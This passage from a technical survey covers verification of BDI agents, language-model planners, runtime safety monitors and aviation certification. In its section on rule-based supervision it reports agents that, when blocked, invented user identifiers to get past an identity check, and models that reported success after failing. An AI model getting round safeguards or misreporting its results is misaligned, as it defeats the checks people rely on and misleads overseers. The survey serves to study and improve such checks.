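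An agent avoids the wait if it already has a plan for every situation. The tool by Léveillé, which generates plans from alternating-time temporal logic, produced 11,025 plans for one of the two agents in its treasure game in just under five minutes. The number follows from the size of the grid, which has four rows and three columns. The agent may be unsure of its own position and its partner's, so there is a plan for every set of rows and columns each of them might occupy. Four rows have 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty sets and three columns have 2³ − 1 = 7, which gives

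15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025.

On a ten-by-ten grid, the same calculation gives about 1.1 trillion plans. Léveillé tested only the small game, in which every action has a predictable result.

The generated plans have mutually exclusive guards, so their order in the library cannot affect the agent's choice. But each plan begins by dropping all the agent's intentions. If the rover used such plans for navigation, a new belief about its position could cancel its return to base. The rover would still believe that it had been recalled, but no new event would trigger the return, so the recall property would fail.

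A guarantee about each plan does not automatically carry over to the agent. In Léveillé's demonstration, one agent that could not go any further right selected a plan whose first step was to move right. The plan was valid because its later steps led to the treasure. However, the agent replaces its plan whenever its beliefs change, so it may never reach those steps. The agents found the treasure in the demonstration, but a general proof would have to cover switching between plans.

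### A language model that writes plans or interprets speech

Automatic planners need an exact description of what each action does, which BDI programs usually lack. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues instead use a language model that relies on the meaning of the actions' names. In their 2025 design, the agent sends the model its goals, beliefs, plans and available actions, then adds the returned plans to its library. A new plan may introduce goals and beliefs the agent has never had, but may contain only actions the agent already knows. They built a prototype with the BDI technology JaKtA and compared the plans that several language models wrote.

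The restriction on actions preserves any property that rules out a particular action altogether, if the agent has no such action. It does not preserve the route property. The model could write

+!inspect(Drum) : {near(Drum, R)} ← +!take(R),

which sends the rover along route R without checking whether R is unsafe. The team could repeat the check after every new plan, or move the rule out of the plans. If the interpreter itself refused to adopt take(r) while the agent believed unsafe(r), and dropped take(r) when that belief arrived, the route property would survive any plan the model wrote. The interpreter would also have to stop new plans from deleting the belief unsafe(r), because a plan could otherwise remove the warning and then take the route.

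"Eventually" properties are harder to protect. Ciatto and colleagues illustrate their design with an agent that searches a grid for an object and can see only the neighbouring squares. If the object is not in sight, one plan asks for a random free direction, moves that way and tries again. The agent has no plan for choosing a random direction, so the model writes one, but this plan selects any direction the agent believes is free, without randomising the choice. If the interpreter takes the first match and the agent's beliefs list north first, an agent at the northern end of a narrow corridor would step south, find north free again, step north and repeat this forever.

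A generated plan may also call the language model to generate more plans. The plan library can then keep growing with no fixed limit, so AJPF cannot search the program in advance.

In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton (2026) has the language model write plan templates together with conditions that should hold afterwards, so the program can test whether a plan worked. A failed test can trigger another attempt, but the test comes too late to enforce a property that something must never happen.

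In other designs, people write the plans and a language model decides when they apply. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, whose plans are written in a restricted form of English. The language model judges whether a plan's guard follows from the agent's beliefs. Since the model can misjudge any guard, a sound check would have to treat every plan for an event as applicable at any time. The route property would then hold only if something other than the guards enforced it.

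Language models can also translate between people and agents. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, in *Let Me Talk to You!*, describe ChatBDI, which lets existing agents written in Jason understand and produce ordinary language. It compares a person's message with the agent's beliefs and plans, and a language model fills in the closest matching template. A mistranslation could not make the rover violate its route property, because AJPF tried every message the agent can receive. But if the operator says "come back when you have finished drum 12" and the translator sends an immediate recall, the rover would leave the drum unfinished, and both properties would still hold. So the claim that the rover does what the operator asked depends on the translation being correct.

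How much harm a misunderstanding does depends on where the agent is used. *Controlled Yet Natural* (Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman, 2025) combines a BDI agent with a language model for child-helpline training, where a misunderstanding would spoil a practice conversation. In a nuclear store, a misunderstanding could send a robot to the wrong place.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and restricting language-model agents. On a benchmark that asks for planning problems to be translated into a formal language, 96.1% of the translations by the language model GPT-4o were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. A program that checks only the grammar would therefore accept most of the wrong translations. The best model trained for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024,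 and newer models may do much better.

### A language model that decides, with rules around it

The language model can also choose the actions, while a BDI program or a set of formal rules decides whether to allow them. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends letting models propose beliefs and draft plans, with explicit rules governing which of these the system adopts and when it revises them. For example, a proposed goal might become an intention only after a feasibility check or a person's approval.

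An engineer can check such a system by treating the language model as part of the environment and assuming it can propose any action at any time. If the BDI program still never accepts an unsafe route, the route property holds for any language model the team installs. This guarantee extends to the rover itself only if every command passes through the program. The recall property holds only if the program can order the return itself, because the language model might never propose it.

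Dantas and colleagues describe tools that check language-model agents at several levels of detail.

| What the tool examines | Example | Reported result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A workflow graph, which fixes the order of calls to models, tools and people | AgentProof | Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval | Plans that the model makes while running |
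| A graph of states derived from a written plan | Ramani and colleagues' method, with GPT-5 | An F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.3% for judging whether plans conform | Whether the graph means the same as the plan |
| Sequences of actions | Agent-C | GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% | Rules that nobody wrote down |
| Single actions | AgentSpec | More than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents prevented | What the agent does next |
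| A statistical model of past runs | ProbGuard | 65% less unsafe behaviour by household agents, which completed 80.4% of tasks | Situations missing from the past runs |

These checks mostly concern what the agent does. With a BDI agent, an analyst can also check whether it took a route it believed was unsafe, because the program stores that belief. A language model has no such record unless its designers add one, and they would then have to show that the model's choices depend on it.

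The verified systems in the review handle plans of five to 30 actions. Dantas and colleagues found no study that applied model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may need hundreds of actions. They rate seven of the field's nine main findings as "very low" certainty, usually because the finding rests on one or two studies in a narrow area.

Blocking unsafe actions may not produce safe, finished work. In a test on customer transactions, a safety system stopped up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the system blocked one approach, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an identity check. The test used two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and nobody has replicated its figures.

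Agent-C's results were better. It prevents the model from generating a forbidden call, so the model produces a permitted one instead. Under these restrictions, GPT-5's task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two studies used different models and methods, so it is unclear which made the difference. But the comparison suggests that a supervisor should offer a permitted alternative when it can, and that the claim that the agent eventually finishes needs its own evidence even when every action is safe.

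### Fixed plans beside a language model's abilities

The VEC123 aircraft agent cannot take on a task that its programmers' plans do not cover. In March 2026, *From Language to Action* reported a test in which language models controlled a simulated robot and worked out for themselves how to carry out two tasks. All the models reliably completed the simpler task, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed both in every trial. The simulator determined whether a run had succeeded, which mattered because the models sometimes reported success after failing.

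The result shows a flexibility that a fixed plan library lacks, but it does not show the limits of what language models can do, because the test had only two tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet dates from 2025. Nobody appears to have given VEC123's agent and a language model the same tasks, and a success rate is not directly comparable with a proof. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) adds that a success rate does not distinguish a run that broke one condition from a run that never came close to its goal.

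The language model was also slow, taking 30 to 150 seconds to answer each request. If two aircraft approach head-on at 150 knots each and the sensor detects the intruder at 20,000 feet, as in the Liverpool study, they would meet about 40 seconds later. The model's quickest answers would leave about ten seconds to turn, and its slowest would come after the collision. Faster models would reduce this problem.

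Some researchers conclude that explicit structure limits what BDI agents can do. *Planning in BDI agents*, a survey, says that designers chose ready-made plans because they need little computation, but that this choice restricts the agents' autonomy and often harms their performance. Meneguzzi, Pereira and Oren, in *Generalised BDI Planning*, add that writing the plans is a heavy burden on the designer. They say the practice arose because planning technology was weak when the first BDI systems appeared. On this view, better planners should replace the fixed plan library. This would make the agent more flexible, but an engineer would have to re-check the new plans or enforce the important rules outside them.

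The alternative is to have the BDI agent supervise, which requires much less capability than doing the whole task. For example, Benjumea and colleagues built a one-plan safety monitor for a nuclear inspection robot. Agiollo and Omicini also want to keep explicit beliefs, goals and intentions in agents that use machine learning. They argue that discarding these concepts weakens the engineering of such systems, though this is a design argument and not a measured result.

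The supervisory role suits machines that have a simple safe response. The inspection robot can usually stop, and a program that handles refunds can decline a payment and call a person. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its supervisor would need verified plans for avoiding the intruder, choosing a landing site and getting there. The supervisor would therefore have to do much of what VEC123's agent already does.

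## Using a verified agent as certification evidence

Before a new type of aircraft can fly in civil airspace, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator, such as the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), that the aircraft meets the regulations. A model checker's result can be part of the evidence, but a regulator can learn little from it alone. When AJPF confirmed the repair to the VEC123 aircraft agent's fuel beliefs, the output that Webster and colleagues published consisted of "no errors detected", the name of a Java class and some statistics. AJPF would have printed "no errors detected" even for a formula that no agent could violate, and the output did not include the formula, the environment model or the versions of the tools.

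### A review procedure

An assessor, the person who judges the evidence, can work through four steps.

| Step | Question to ask | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1. From regulation to formula | Where did each part of the regulation go? | A part is missing from the formula, and nobody else is responsible for it |
| 2. Environment model | Which inputs can the model supply, and why can the real agent receive no others? | The developers removed inputs only so that the search would finish |
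| 3. Program | Does the aircraft run the same plans, on the same interpreter, as the checker did? | Someone rewrote the program for the checker, or changed it after the check |
| 4. Tools | How would anyone notice a wrong verdict? | The evidence covers only one tool in a chain |

One of VEC123's 23 properties, based on a rule about flying over towns, shows how the first step works. Without the CAA's written permission, an aircraft over a congested area has to stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest fixed obstacle within 600 metres. With shortened names, the formula is

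□((B alert1000 ∧ airborne) → ◇B flight_phase(emergency_avoid)),

where "airborne" is shorthand for the agent not believing that it is waiting, taxiing, taking off or landing.

| Part of the rule | Counterpart in the formula | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Congested area, highest obstacle, 600 metres | The alert from the detect-and-avoid sensor | The sensor raises the alert whenever these conditions hold |
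| Staying above 1,000 feet | Eventually entering the emergency-avoid phase | The aircraft then climbs in time |
| Exception for written permission | None | None, because leaving it out makes the formula stricter |
| Take-off and landing | Exempt | A regulation that allows the exemption |

The second row needs the most attention. In the emergency-avoid phase, the planner steers VEC123 to the right, which does not help an aircraft that is too low over a town. The proof does not cover the planner's choice of route, so an assessor should ask for separate evidence that the aircraft would climb.

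The assessor should also ask about checks that failed. If the developers responded to a failure by changing the formula, they should be able to explain why the old one was wrong. Otherwise they may have weakened the formula until the agent passed. A search that ran out of memory before finding a violation should not be counted as a pass.

Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, provide a useful example for the second and third steps. They used SPIN to examine part of ICAROUS, NASA's prototype software for unmanned aircraft, which decides when to engage functions such as avoiding traffic. (ICAROUS is not a BDI agent.) Their model fixes the length of the flight plan at six, which they justify by arguing that the program's logic does not fundamentally depend on the length. An assessor can confirm this by reading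 the code. They also left out the module that monitors traffic, so their results do not cover how the software reacts to its warnings. This was reasonable for a first study, but a certification case would have to cover those reactions.

The ICAROUS code is in C++, Python and a language that links the two. Humphrey and Muñoz wrote the SPIN model by hand and kept its names and procedures close to those in the code so that people could compare them, but the comparison still depends on a careful reader. AJPF needs no such comparison if the aircraft uses the same interpreter. The assessor still needs a record of the exact versions, because a later change to a plan may require a new check.

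### What aviation software standards require

Developers of civil airborne software usually obtain approval by meeting the objectives of DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA. They derive detailed requirements from general ones, write code to meet the detailed requirements and verify each stage. A supplement, DO-333, explains how formal methods can satisfy some of the objectives. Another document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which means showing that a tool is dependable enough for its job.

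In an example from the slides *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools*, developers model the logic that switches a flight guidance system between modes, then use a model checker to show that the detailed requirements comply with the general ones. Cofer and Miller, in *DO 333 case studies*, applied model checking, theorem proving and a form of static analysis to a two-channel flight guidance system. They produced evidence for DO-178C's verification objectives, but did not intend the work as a complete certification effort.

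A BDI agent could fit into this scheme. For VEC123, "request a new route when airspace on the route closes" would be a general requirement, and AJPF could provide evidence that the plans meet it. DO-178C allows developers to prove properties of source code if they also show that the properties hold for the executable program. But with Gwendolen, the interpreter, the Java libraries and the Java virtual machine all come between the plans and the aircraft's processor.

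All of this software would be on the aircraft, so all of it would need approval. DO-332, the supplement on object-oriented software, would apply too, because Java is an object-oriented language. The applicant would have to show at least that:

- the interpreter follows the semantics of the language, and the virtual machine executes the interpreter correctly;
- every reasoning cycle finishes in time, including any inference needed to check guards;
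- the agent never runs out of memory, even if it keeps acquiring beliefs; and
- the virtual machine never delays an urgent decision while it reclaims memory.

AJPF's statistics suggest that the last point would take some work. During the successful fuel check, the program created about 136 million Java objects, or roughly 217,000 for each arrival at a state, and freed all but about 83,000 of them. These figures come from a search, not a flight, but they suggest that the agent would depend heavily on the virtual machine reclaiming memory in flight.

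Some developers might avoid Java. *Practical Model Checking*, a set of slides with data up to 2002, reports that NASA had not adopted embedded Java and used C and C++ for control. A manufacturer with the same preference today would have to rewrite the agent and its interpreter in C or C++. AJPF would then have checked a different program from the one on the aircraft, which suggests a problem with the third step.

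### Qualifying the checker

Developers have to qualify a verification tool if they rely on its verdict in place of other checks and nobody verifies that verdict independently. A team that used AJPF only to find faults, and still carried out all the usual reviews and tests, would not have to qualify it. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that a team would have to qualify AJPF to count its verdict as certification evidence.

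If AJPF's interpreter sometimes selects the wrong plan, it does so both during the check and on the aircraft, so the checker may report the resulting violation. But if AJPF interprets a formula incorrectly or skips a state in its search, the aircraft's software is unaffected and nothing on board would reveal the mistake. Qualification has to concentrate on this second kind of error.

NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* explains that developers had rarely qualified formal methods tools, so the agency commissioned studies in 2014–2016 to find out whether qualifying them was feasible. In one study, the company Kestrel Technology led a team that simulated qualifying two existing sets of tools. According to the *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, the project also investigated how to reduce the risks of using several tools in a chain.

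AJPF with export to SPIN is such a chain. Even a fully qualified SPIN would not detect a state that the exporter had left out. Similarly, qualifying Java PathFinder would cover only part of AJPF, because AJPF's developers added their own search and interpreters.

Another contractor, Rockwell Collins, worked with the University of Iowa on Kind 2, a model checker that can handle infinitely many states. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues produced a qualification package for Kind 2. They also demonstrated an alternative in which the tool writes a proof certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program can check. A team using this alternative has to qualify only the program that checks certificates.

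This approach would help with only half of AJPF's task. A small qualified program could check that every run in AJPF's exported graph satisfies the formula. But to check that the graph contains every state the agent can reach, the program would have to execute the interpreter again or rely on a separate proof. The part of AJPF that generates the states would therefore still need qualification.

### A framework with three layers

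DO-178C applies to software in general and contains relatively little about programs that take over a pilot's decisions. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) proposes dividing an autonomous system into three layers, each with its own evidence. The layers organise the certification argument, and the software need not have the same structure.

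| Layer | Example on an unmanned aircraft | What the evidence has to show | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Autopilot | The aircraft flies competently in a wide range of realistic conditions | Simulation, testing and analysis of the control system |
| Rules | Rules of the Air | The system follows the rules in normal situations | Model checking, theorem proving, runtime monitoring and testing |
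| Principles | Airmanship | In unexpected situations, the system chooses well, even if it has to break a rule | Model checking if the priorities are explicit, and test scenarios otherwise |

The main new idea is to separate the rules layer from the principles layer. This separation requires developers to say when their agent may break a rule and how it then decides what to do. Fisher and colleagues describe checking unmanned aircraft against the Rules of the Air as necessary but not sufficient. They call the Ethan agent, which ranks its options by the ethical concerns each violates, an initial attempt at the principles layer. That layer has the weakest support. They recommend test scenarios for systems without explicit ethical reasoning, but they knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer.

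To find out what to verify, they suggest starting from the way regulators license people for the same job. Developers would consider four things:

1. **What the licence tests.** A written exam works for people because they cannot memorise everything and have to understand the subject. Software could store every answer without being able to apply it, so it needs scenarios or proofs instead.
2. **What the licence takes for granted.** Nobody tests whether a pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts.
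3. **Which laws apply, and when breaking them is justified.** A failing aircraft should enter a forbidden but unpopulated area if the alternative is to crash among people.
4. **What the controls assume about their user.** A cockpit's designers expect the pilot to notice if a wing comes off, so they may not provide a sensor for it.

Some requirements no longer apply. An agent does not need to be assessed for aggression, and an autopilot used only at cruising altitude does not have to meet the requirements for landing.

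Under the framework, regulators would also have to spell out behaviour that nobody would normally think to prohibit, and say how much work the system has to do. For example, an air traffic control program could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft. A requirement to grant take-off requests within a reasonable time would rule that out.

Fisher and colleagues proposed this plan for certification but did not take a system through it. They illustrated its layers with seven kinds of system, from robot vacuum cleaners to self-driving cars, and wrote in 2020 that such systems were not likely to be certified at that time. None of the verification studies in the earlier sections reports that a regulator certified its BDI agent. A manufacturer could have obtained approval without publishing its evidence, but applicants have no known example to follow.

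### What regulators have asked for

As Webster and colleagues summarise it, the CAA's 2010 guidance required unmanned aircraft in civil airspace to be no less safe than crewed aircraft, to behave equivalently to them, and to be transparent to other airspace users and air traffic control. A proof that an agent follows the Rules of the Air bears most directly on equivalent behaviour. In 2011, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, called a remote pilot essential for unmanned aircraft operating near other civil aircraft. Under the 2011 guidance, an agent could assist the remote pilot or take over if the communication link failed, but not replace the pilot.

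These documents are too old to show what the CAA or EASA would accept in 2025 or 2026. An applicant would need to check their current guidance, particularly whether it allows a program to make a pilot's decisions without a person ready to intervene.

Webster and colleagues also describe a deadlock in which manufacturers want settled regulations before they invest in autonomous aircraft, while regulators are reluctant to write them before they have experience of such aircraft in routine use. They suggest that both sides could examine verified agents in realistic flight simulators, at a much lower cost than flight trials.

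### Rules and judgement

The argument for certifying agents against rules like those for pilots is that regulators already judge pilots partly by their knowledge of the rules. An oral or written exam tests only a few situations, whereas a model checker covers every situation in its environment model. An assessor can also use an agent's beliefs to tell why it acted, for example whether a vehicle was speeding because it had the wrong speed limit or because it was avoiding an accident.

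The objection is that a pilot's licence depends on much more than the exam. An examiner can assume that a candidate has common sense and wants to survive. Pilots also learn some things by feel, such as which sounds and vibrations signal a problem. Fisher and colleagues leave open how an autonomous system could acquire such knowledge. They cite an Airbus A380 whose engine exploded in 2010, setting off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The crew worked out what had happened and landed safely. An agent with a rule for each alert might not have reached the same conclusion.

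According to Fisher and colleagues, current approaches to certification often assume that developers can list every hazard in advance and that the list will not change. Under that assumption, a proof about a fixed set of percepts is good evidence, but it is weak evidence when the agent is meant to replace a pilot, because a pilot also has to handle events that nobody listed.

The argument from rules is therefore convincing for an agent with a limited role, such as requesting routes and responding to alerts during the cruise, with a pilot available for everything else, but it does not justify giving the agent a pilot's whole job. Even in the limited role, the applicant has to show that the agent hands over to the pilot when something unexpected happens. A model checker can confirm that the agent hands over whenever it believes something is wrong, but the agent can form that belief only from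 the percepts its designers provided.
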